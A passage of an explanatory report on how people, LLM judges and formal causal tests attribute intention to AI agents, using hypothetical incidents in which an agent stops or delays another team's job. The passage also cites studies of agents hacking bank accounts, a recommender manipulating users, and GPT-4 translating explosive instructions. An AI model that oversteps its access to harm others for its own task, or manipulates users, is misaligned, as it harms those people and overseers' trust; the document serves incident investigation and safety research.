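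Others think that people want to blame the chairman and stretch the meaning of "intentional" to justify it. If anger caused this, people with blunted emotional responses should show a smaller effect. Liane Young and colleagues tested this in 2006 with patients who had damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, and the patients answered much as other people do. A less emotional kind of blame could still explain the effect. But in the German study, the minority who said that the harm was not intentional still gave the chairman an average of 3.7 on a blame scale from 1 to 6, so people can blame him without calling the harm intentional.

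A third proposal is that people respond to a broken norm, whether or not they approve of the norm. In another of Knobe's experiments, a businessman in Nazi Germany makes changes purely for profit, knowing that they will violate a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. Most participants said that he violated the law intentionally, although they presumably thought the violation was good. When the changes instead complied with the law, most said that he didn't comply intentionally. It is hard to explain these answers as a wish to blame him.

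Edouard Machery argued that people see a bad side effect as a cost the agent accepts in exchange for a benefit, and that they regard accepting a cost as intentional. This explanation, which Kirfel and Phillips (2022) list among the competing accounts, doesn't involve morality. In Machery's test, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie. In one version he learns that it now costs a dollar more, and in the other that it comes in a free commemorative cup. He doesn't care about the extra dollar or the cup. Nearly everyone said he intentionally paid the extra dollar, but fewer than half said he intentionally got the cup.

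Finally, the question itself may pressure people to call the harm intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman pointed out that answering "No, he didn't harm the environment intentionally" sounds like an excuse for the chairman. Knobe's participants had already had a chance to blame him on a separate scale, which should have relieved some of that pressure. But when Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman did, few chose the one in which he harmed the environment intentionally. They preferred descriptions in which he did so *knowingly*.

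Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue that the differences between groups almost certainly rule out a single true explanation. That seems too strong, because one mechanism could be stronger in some people than in others. Still, each proposal has some support, and the last three all suggest that when people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they may mean that he knew of a reason to stop and carried on. Whether an AI agent did the same is also worth recording, and the agent in the delayed job did. But this doesn't show whether the plan needed the harm.

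Asking what the agent knew doesn't completely remove the problem. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found in 2010 that people are also more willing to say that the chairman *knew* the programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. The same effect could influence an investigator deciding whether an agent foresaw a harm or caused it by accident.

### Means and side effects in moral dilemmas

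People use "intentionally" loosely, but their moral judgments distinguish means from side effects. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. Participants' judgments followed all three, but when they explained their judgments, they generally cited the principles about action and contact, not the one about means.

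Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put moral dilemmas to many people online, including a version of Thomson's looping track. 56% thought it permissible to divert the trolley towards a man on the loop when his body would stop it, compared with 72% when a heavy object behind him would stop it and his death was only a side effect. Most respondents agreed with Thomson that the diversion is permissible in both cases, but the difference suggests that some non-philosophers share McMahan's intuition.

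*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 results from 24,058 participants. On average, people judged harm used as a means 0.87 standard deviations more severely than harm caused as a side effect, though Feltz and May describe the difference as small overall. Its size depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact, such as pushing someone. An AI agent that stops another team's job makes no such contact, so readers of incident reports may feel little difference between a harm the agent needed and one it only expected. Investigators therefore can't rely on their own outrage to tell the two apart.

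Cushman and Young (2011) present evidence that the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect affects moral judgment indirectly, by changing how people see the non-moral facts of a case. If so, a description that obscures the agent's plan can change people's moral judgment without anyone noticing.

### Judging machines

Participants in these experiments judged other people. To find out whether people judge machines the same way, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either many people fell ill, or nobody did because rain diluted the fertiliser.

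Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Participants thought the act much more wrong if Jarvis knew, and this was equally true of the person, the company and the robot. They were willing to say that the robot knew, even when Stuart and Kneer gave them the option of saying that it "knew" in quotation marks. They also agreed more that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water if Jarvis knew it would happen, although the average answer was still on the side of disagreement and the story gave no reason to think that Jarvis wanted pollution. Someone who made the same inference when writing an incident report could record a foreseen side effect as a means.

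Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people become wary of excusing the responsible humans once there are real victims.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments in which 5,904 people judged events, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave, as the work of either a human or a machine. In the statistical model César Hidalgo describes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the wrongness of a human's act depended on perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention, so a harmful accident could be forgiven, whereas the wrongness of a machine's act depended almost entirely on harm. Participants also seldom saw machines as fully deliberate or wholly innocent. They therefore judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents,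 but less harshly for harm that seemed deliberate.

These findings conflict, since in the fertiliser story the robot's knowledge made a large difference and the harm didn't make people judge it more harshly. Stuart and Kneer varied the knowledge directly, while Hidalgo's model relates participants' ratings to one another. The fertiliser experiment is therefore better evidence that people can take a machine's state of mind into account, though it used only one story. Investigators should be careful not to treat an agent's accident as deliberate just because the damage was large, or to infer from its knowledge alone that it wanted the harm.

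Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a language-model agent, which neither of the other two projects did. In their scenario, the agent makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They varied whose idea the hacking was, and about 160 people rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Foreseeability: AI | Foreseeability: user |
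|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

In the middle row, the agent chooses hacking as a means to an innocent goal, as in many real incidents. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants directly whether the AI intended the losses, but they think participants were picking out whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint. Participants' answers were almost the same whether or not the AI had also chosen the goal.

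The foreseeability ratings are more worrying. Participants thought the AI less able to foresee the outcome when the user suggested the hacking, even though the AI carries out the hacking in all three versions and it is no harder to predict in that one that hacked customers will lose money. Their view of who was in charge seems to have affected their view of what the AI could foresee. In a further experiment, adding the developer to the story made participants attribute the outcome less to the user, but not less to the AI.

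In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms involving generative AI, such as a loss of data. About 36% of them assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of its share to the user or the victim.

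Researchers' descriptions can encourage people to see intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects to papers that describe models as having beliefs and goals when their experiments don't support this description. One paper reported "spontaneous deception" by a model that had simply followed an instruction to write positive comments about a company's research.

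### Models as judges

AI agents produce far more logs than people can read, so developers often have other models read them first. Those models may not be neutral either. In an early test, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), researchers gave the chairman stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 hundreds of times. It assigned the highest level of blame for the harm in every run, and the highest level of praise for the help in 516 of 520. Human participants give the chairman little praise, so the model's answers didn't closely match theirs. Because its answers varied so little, running one model a hundred times can't replace consulting a hundred reviewers.

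Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested language models for the side-effect effect. They used 80 short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the character caused the effect. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for bad effects than for good ones, before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

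| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people who rated some of the same stories in an earlier study had a gap of 3.15. These models are small by current standards, so the results can't show how large the gap is in the models that developers now use as judges. But the gap was largest in the biggest model, so the results give no reason to expect that scale alone will remove it.

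Raimondi and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the gap. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they replaced the activity in one middle layer of the fine-tuned model with the activity from the same model before fine-tuning. In the three smaller models in the table, the gap fell to 0.03 or less. Average scores on four general tests fell by about one percentage point at most, though Mistral lost almost ten points on a test of truthfulness. The method requires access to a model's internal workings and to its earlier version, which outside investigators rarely have. A model with no gap treats good and bad effects alike, but its ratings could be equally wrong for both.

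### Safeguards for investigators

The most direct precaution these experiments suggest is to finish analysing the plan before learning how serious the harm was. Knobe's paper begins by describing the chairman's side effect only as "x", and investigators could do the same. One person would replace each effect in the log with a letter. A second person would decide whether the plan needed x and whether the agent did anything to make x happen, and only then learn that x was a colleague's lost night of work. This won't work for a famous incident, or where the commands reveal the damage. The second person can judge recklessness only after learning what the harm was, because whether a risk was justified depends on what was at stake.

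The evidence for hiding the effect from investigators is indirect. The chairman experiments show that changing the effect changes whether people call it intentional, but not that hiding it makes professional investigators more accurate.

The evidence on how to word the questions is more direct, though it comes from ordinary people reading short stories. Guglielmo and Malle's participants rarely chose "intentionally" when a better description was available. A reviewer should therefore be able to say that the agent expected the harm, or that it had a reason to stop and carried on, without saying that it wanted the harm. Printing a definition at the top of the form probably won't be enough. Definitions made no difference in Chandrashekar's replications and didn't stop participants in Shen and colleagues' experiments from confusing knowledge with recklessness.

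Investigators can also check for the bias by writing a second version of the log, in which the side effect is a benefit, and giving it to a different reviewer. If the first reviewer calls the delay a means and the second calls the early finish a side effect, the label depends on something other than the plan. With a model as the judge, this check takes almost no effort and can be done for every case, and the gap that Raimondi and colleagues measured can serve as its score.

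Agreement between reviewers is a weaker check than it seems. Nine out of ten Germans said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, even though his plan didn't depend on the harm, so a panel drawn from them would have agreed almost unanimously that it was intentional.

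## Formal tests of an artificial agent's intention

Another way to limit this bias is to replace reviewers' answers with a calculation. Several research groups have tried to define intention precisely enough for a program to check it. They share the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason to act as it did. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth.

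Not everyone expects such definitions to work. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems.

### Causal models and influence diagrams

A causal model is a set of variables, with an equation for each one that works out its value from its causes. A simple model of the stopped job has four variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

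- *A*: the agent sends the command to stop the other team's job. If *A* = 0, it waits, leaving the other team alone and using whatever machines are free.
- *S*: the other team's job stops. *S* = *A*.
- *M*: the agent gets the machines. *M* = *S*.
- *F*: the agent finishes by midnight. The probability is 0.90 if *M* = 1 and 0.30 if *M* = 0.

The randomness in *F* comes from causes outside the model, such as how fast the machines run tonight. Modellers represent these causes with *exogenous* variables, which have probabilities but no equations.

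To work out what would have happened in other circumstances, a modeller *intervenes* on a variable by deleting its equation, setting it to a chosen value and recalculating its effects. This differs from observing the variable, since someone who sees that the other job has stopped will infer that the agent sent the command. Setting *S* to 1 while *A* stays at 0 describes a night when the agent waits and the other job stops for a different reason, such as a bug in its own code.

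An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to a causal model. People usually draw it with circles for ordinary variables, squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities, and arrows from causes to effects. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action from what the agent can observe. Utility is a number representing how much a result is worth to the agent, and it doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Most of the definitions below assume that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, the average over possible results weighted by their probabilities.

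### The midnight job in numbers

Suppose finishing on time has a utility of 1 for the agent, and the effort of sending the stop command reduces utility by 0.05. Stopping the other job has an expected utility of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, while waiting has an expected utility of 0.30. The agent therefore stops the job.

If *S* is set to 1 whatever the agent does, the stoppage is guaranteed. Waiting then gives the agent the machines with no deduction from its utility, so the expected utility of waiting rises to 0.90. This exceeds 0.85, so the agent would switch to waiting. The agent therefore sent the command to bring about the stoppage, which means it intended the stoppage.

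In the delayed job, *A* = 1 means running at full load, which also reduces utility by 0.05. The agent finishes with probability 0.90 at full load and 0.30 if it waits. A new variable, *D*, is 1 if the other team finishes late, and *D* = *A*. The expected utilities are again 0.85 and 0.30, so the agent runs at full load. If we guarantee the delay by setting *D* to 1, the expected utility of waiting is still 0.30, because the other team's lateness doesn't make the agent's own calculation more likely to finish. The agent would still run at full load, so the delay was a side effect.

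The test also distinguishes intended from unintended events within one case. In the stopped job, the other team's results arrive late, the next morning. If the late results are guaranteed but the stoppage is not, waiting stays at 0.30, so the agent intended the stoppage but not the late results.

The test doesn't separate foreseen side effects from accidents, because the agent intends neither. To tell them apart, an investigator also needs to know how likely the agent thought the harm was. In the case of the deleted files, the agent's model of the situation doesn't include another team's loss.

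### Three published definitions

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, wanted to explain how people infer intentions from actions. They start with the best outcome that the agent can foresee under its optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest product of utility and probability. They then look for the parts of that outcome on which the choice of policy depends. If *ID* is the influence diagram and *σ\** its optimal policy, a set of events *I* is intended when:

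- the optimal policy for *ID* without *I* differs from *σ\**
- no smaller set of events has the same effect

On Thomson's ordinary side track, the agent would still divert the trolley if the one person's death were removed from the diagram, but not if the rescue of the five were removed, because diverting would then achieve nothing and incur a small penalty for departing from the default. On the looping track, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

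They also apply the definition to whole plans. In one of their cases, an agent diverts a trolley away from one person and towards five, but intends to throw a second switch that will send it down an empty track. The first step looks terrible if an observer ignores the second. An AI agent that pauses another team's job to move it to a faster machine could look equally bad in a log that omits the move.

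Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use causal models and *fix* outcomes instead of removing them. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of the agent's action *a*, by the agent's own beliefs. Let EU(*a′*, *Y* as under *a*) be the expected utility of an alternative *a′* if the variables in *Y* took the values that *a* would have given them. The agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* if some set *Y* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

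1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, *Y* as under *a*) for at least one alternative *a′* in a chosen *reference set*.
2. No smaller part of *Y* meets the first condition.

The larger set *Y* covers agents with more than one reason to act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that he intended neither. Guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to act, so he intended both. The second condition keeps side effects out of the set, since a bystander's death would add nothing to it.

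Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the value of a variable that the agent wanted as the best value the agent thinks possible. They measure blameworthiness separately, by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. By this measure, the agents in the two midnight jobs are equally blameworthy for the stoppage and the delay, because each guaranteed an event that waiting would have prevented.

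Ward and colleagues object that the "best value" rule can credit an agent with intending something it can't influence. They imagine an app that recommends videos and earns utility from viewing time. If the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, that may be the best possible outcome for the app, although it did nothing to cause it. Their own definition therefore fixes outcomes only in particular *settings*, meaning particular values of the exogenous variables. Under a policy *π*, the agent intentionally causes *O* in a setting *e* if there are a set *Y* that includes *O*, a group of settings for each variable in *Y* (which must include *e* for the variables in *O*), and an alternative policy *π′* such that:

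- EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′*, *Y* as under *π* in those settings)
- no smaller choice of variables or settings would be enough

One paper proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

In the midnight job, the settings distinguish the nights on which the agent intentionally causes its success from those on which it doesn't. Suppose that the agent would finish with or without the extra machines on 30% of nights, only with them on 60%, and not at all on 10%. Guaranteeing success on the 60% of nights is enough to raise the value of waiting to 0.90, so the agent intentionally causes its success only on those nights, and not on the 30% when it would have finished anyway.

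This makes sense for success but is odd for the stoppage. Guaranteeing the stoppage on the same 60% of nights is also enough, so on a strict reading the agent doesn't *intentionally* stop the other job on the remaining nights. Yet it sends the same command for the same reason every night, without knowing which kind of night it is. For an incident report, the simpler test without settings gives the better answer.

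### Incentives to control and incentives to affect

Developers may want to know before an agent runs whether its task gives it a reason to interfere with something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an optimal agent can gain or lose utility through its influence on a variable.

The definition requires a way to isolate one route by which a decision has effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, one can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed to what it would have been with the lecture online.

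Let *U* be the agent's utility, and let *X* under *d* be the value that *X* would have taken if the agent had made decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy:

- E[*U*, with *X* as under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where E is the expected value. In the stopped job, E[*U*] is 0.85. If the agent sends the command but *S* stays at the value it would have had under waiting, expected utility drops to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the stoppage. In the delayed job, changing whether the other team is late leaves the agent's utility at 0.85, so it has no such incentive on the delay.

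A developer can often check for these incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Ward and colleagues later proved that the same rule holds for their definition of intention. If no such path exists, the developer can rule the incentive out. A path shows only that the incentive is possible.

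Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may get more clicks by manipulating the user. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Manipulation then doesn't increase the reward, though the posts might still change the user's opinions as a side effect.

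Carey (2024), in the thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, covers such side effects with *impact incentives*. Choose a baseline policy *π′*, a measure *δ* of how far apart two values are, and a threshold *c*. There is an impact incentive on a variable *W* if, for every optimal policy *π*:

- E[*δ*(*W* under *π*, *W* under *π′*)] > *c*

There can be an impact incentive on *W* even if *W* doesn't affect the agent's utility. In the delayed job, the best policy makes the other team late while waiting would not, so there is an impact incentive on the delay.

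A developer could respond by penalising the agent for making the other team late. But Carey points out that such a penalty gives the agent a reason to control the other team's finishing time, in order to keep it near the baseline. The developer may want this, but it gives the agent a goal for something it previously affected only as a side effect.

Carey also distinguishes *additive* from *subtractive* intent. Additive intent is what the guarantee test used so far detects, by guaranteeing the outcome under the alternative policy. Intent is subtractive if the agent's policy would be no better than the alternative once it lost its effect on the outcome.

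The two can give different results. In the earlier case based on Frances Kamm's distinction, running at full load works only because the other team's delay leaves enough room on the shared disk. Suppose the agent is certain to fail at full load if the other job keeps up. There is subtractive intent, because preventing the delay makes full load worthless, but no additive intent, because guaranteeing the delay doesn't make waiting any better. The table applies all four tests, with waiting as both the alternative and the baseline. Its entries are calculated from the definitions in these works, none of which discusses the midnight job.

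| Test | Stopped job: the stoppage | Delayed job: the delay | Disk case: the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the event and wait (intended if at least 0.85) | 0.90, intended | 0.30, not intended | 0.30, not intended |
| Prevent the event and act anyway (intended if at most 0.30) | 0.25, intended | 0.85, not intended | −0.05, intended |
| Instrumental control incentive | yes | no | yes |
| Impact incentive | yes | yes | yes |

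Of the two tests of intention, only the guarantee test agrees with Bratman's informal marks in the disk case.

### Scoring a policy

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from the agent's policy and don't need to know its utilities. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. For a given event, a program calculates three probabilities: P(actual), that the agent's own policy will lead to the event, and P(max) and P(min), the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. These give two scores:

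- scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)
- intention-quotient = (P(actual) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The scope of agency measures how much influence the agent had over the event. The intention-quotient is 1 if the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it did as much as possible to avoid it.

They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They required a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In the original scene, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to change the result. They therefore generated variations of the scene with a different road surface, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no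 truck. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intention.

They compared this car with two others in the same scene. One ended with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention. The other stayed at about 0.53 even after they examined 100 scenes, so they reached no conclusion about it.

The variations are the most useful part of the method because they can reveal differences between policies that look almost the same in the original accident. But the quotient measures how effectively a policy leads to an event, not whether the event was its purpose. In the delayed job, running at full load always makes the other team late and waiting never does, so both scores are 1. The stopped job gets the same scores for the stoppage. The method would therefore give evidence of intention in both cases, although the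 delay was useless to the agent.

Adding more options to the model can help test whether an agent intended a harm. Suppose full load made the other team late only half the time, while stopping that team's job made it late every time. Full load would then have a quotient of 0.5 for lateness, because an agent that wanted the team to be late would have been more likely to succeed by stopping the job. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention, partly because a policy doesn't show what the agent believed.

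### Automated double effect

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord went further and automated the moral judgment. They write the doctrine's conditions in a formal logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. A program can then try to prove that an action meets those conditions. They treat the reason for an action as proportionate if its good effects outweigh the bad by a set margin.

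Developers could use this logic to build an agent that follows the doctrine or to check an existing one, but someone has to supply the agent's intentions. Ward and colleagues make the same point about logical frameworks generally, which usually treat intention as a basic notion without defining it. A program could prove that stopping the other team's job violates the doctrine only after an investigator had established that the agent stopped the job to get its machines.

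### Tests on trained agents

Nobody can directly read the utilities and beliefs of a trained neural network, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. As in their first definition, the outcome may be part of a larger set, provided no smaller set would be enough to change the policy. They prove that the two definitions match if the agent adopts the best policy after any intervention and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so.

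They first applied it to agents that other researchers had trained to play a video game called CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The player has to collect a coin, which in the original training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept heading for the right-hand end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change what the agent did, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin, although in the original levels both agents would have seemed equally intent on getting it.

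Ward and colleagues also applied the definition to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding to the prompt a sentence that guaranteed some outcome. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Because guaranteeing medical help changed the answer, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

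In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and carried on if the user had mentioned an apple instead. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then went back to bananas, so getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

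In the last test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a simple application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it taught the user by mistake. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 recognised or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm. A test of this kind is reliable only if the intervention changes nothing else that affects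 the agent's decision, which is hard to ensure when the intervention is a sentence.

These were individual demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues had to judge whether an answer had changed in meaning. The demonstrations show how the definition works but don't measure how often it gives the right result.

### Where the tests break

The calculation for the delayed job assumed that the agent valued finishing on time. If it instead cared only about the other team's lateness, and valued that at 1, running at full load would be worth 0.95 and waiting would be worth 0. It would still run at full load, so an observer couldn't tell from that one action which utilities it had. But if the delay were guaranteed, waiting would be worth 1, so this agent did intend the delay.

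Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infer an agent's intention by starting with probabilities for what the agent might want and updating them after seeing what it does. The result depends on the starting probabilities. When an agent diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two, participants infer that the agent meant to kill the two. If the one is the agent's brother, they infer that the agent was protecting him. Starting probabilities are harder to choose for AI agents, because investigators have much less experience of what AI agents tend to want than of what people want.

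The answer also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose the agent stops team A's job when it could have stopped team B's with slightly more effort. Stopping A's job is worth 0.85 and stopping B's is worth 0.84. If the investigator compares the action only with stopping B's job, guaranteeing the machines leaves that alternative at 0.84, because it already provides them, so the test result is that the agent didn't intend to get machines. If the investigator also considers waiting, the test gives the expected result, that the agent did intend to get them.

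Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which actions belong in the reference set. They suggest including the default action, which is often to do nothing, and sometimes the action that society would regard as moral. In one of their examples, a man saves George. He could instead have saved both Tom and Jim, but that would have ruined his new shoes. Comparing his choice with doing nothing shows only that he intended to save George. Comparing it with saving the other two also shows that he intended to spare his shoes. An investigator could similarly compare the delayed job with running at full load after warning the other team, to see whether the agent skipped the warning to save effort.

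The choice of variables brings back the closeness problem. On the looping track, the agent intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but it intends his death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Likewise, whether the agent that reads a private file intends the breach of confidentiality depends on whether the modeller separates the breach from obtaining the data, so the mathematics can't settle a dispute about how to describe the act.

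A formal test can even give different results for the same program, depending on how much of it we treat as the agent. Carey discusses a program that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent seeking reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, the future state is a side effect.

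The tests also have difficulty when each of several reasons would have been enough. In the earlier full-load pair, one agent acts to speed up the calculation and the other to get another team's vacant turn, though either effect alone would be enough to meet the deadline. With the same numbers as before, guaranteeing either effect raises the value of waiting to 0.90, so under the guarantee test both agents intended both effects. Subtractive intent gives the same result, because full load loses its advantage only if both effects disappear, so the smallest set again contains both.

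These agents have the same beliefs, utilities and options, so the tests can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence of how each agent reached its decision or what it did later.

Finally, the tests are least reliable for agents that don't optimise. Suppose training has rewarded an agent for stopping other teams' jobs so often that it now sends the stop command at the start of every task, even when plenty of machines are free. Guaranteeing free machines doesn't change its behaviour, so by the behavioural definition it doesn't intend to get them. Yet the agent formed the habit because stopping jobs used to free machines. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent that reacts erratically to any change in its prompt will seem to intend whatever the investigator guarantees.

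*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions earn rewards without learning to predict what those actions will do. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, by which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't explicitly require planning. An agent rewarded for a result in training might count as wanting it, and training makes the agent more likely to take the actions that produce it. But the paper concedes that calling this tendency a belief may stretch the word, because the agent has no model of what its actions will do.

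*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm instead. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This test doesn't depend on what a habitual agent believes, but it identifies something closer to the designer's intention than the agent's. The habit of stopping other teams' jobs may reflect neither intention, because training can reinforce a habit that no designer wanted and that the agent no longer has a reason to follow.

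## Evidence of intention in language-model agents

An agent that stops other teams' jobs out of habit can leave the same log as one that stops them to get machines. Formal tests can distinguish these cases only if an investigator can find out what the agent believes and wants. Researchers disagree about how to find this out when the agent runs on a language model, and some doubt that such an agent has beliefs or desires at all.

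### Whether language models have intentions

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict many systems by treating them as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to them. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by asking what a player who wants to win would do than by studying its circuits. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. On this view, the agent in the stopped-job example intended to free machines if that assumption helps predict what it does next, such as sending the command again when the other job restarts. When two goals predict the same behaviour equally well, Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which one the system has.

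Realists about mental states require more than successful prediction. Jerry Fodor held that a person who wants something has an internal representation of it that helps cause their behavior. By this standard, something inside the model must represent the machines coming free and help produce the stop command. Two agents that behave identically could then differ in what they intend. It is hard to show that an agent meets this standard, because few investigators can examine a model's internal activity.

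Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a third view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest that a model produces text to fit a character, and that the goals belong to the character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a human player chooses an object at the start and keeps it in mind. A model can answer every question consistently, but if someone regenerates its last answer, it may reveal a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, so it seems never to have chosen one. An agent's plan could be unsettled in the same way until the agent writes it down. Shanahan and colleagues don't think this makes role-play safe, because a model playing a character who fears shutdown can still take real actions, such as sending an email.

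Sceptics deny that language-model agents have intentions. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", arguing that the models put words together by probability without reference to meaning. That was before these models operated shells and browsers, and the comparison fits less well when an agent revises a plan over hundreds of steps. A sceptic can reply that behaviour can look planned even when no one planned it.

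The table shows which claims about the stopped job each view would allow in an incident report. The wording is inferred from the general positions.

| View | What the report could assert |
|---|---|
| Dennett | The agent intended to free the machines, because assuming so predicts its other commands |
| Realism | The agent behaved as if it intended to free the machines; a stronger claim needs evidence of the internal state that caused the command |
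| Role-play | Under these instructions, the model produced a character that intended to free the machines |
| Scepticism | The agent sends the command when machines are scarce and doesn't send it when they are free |

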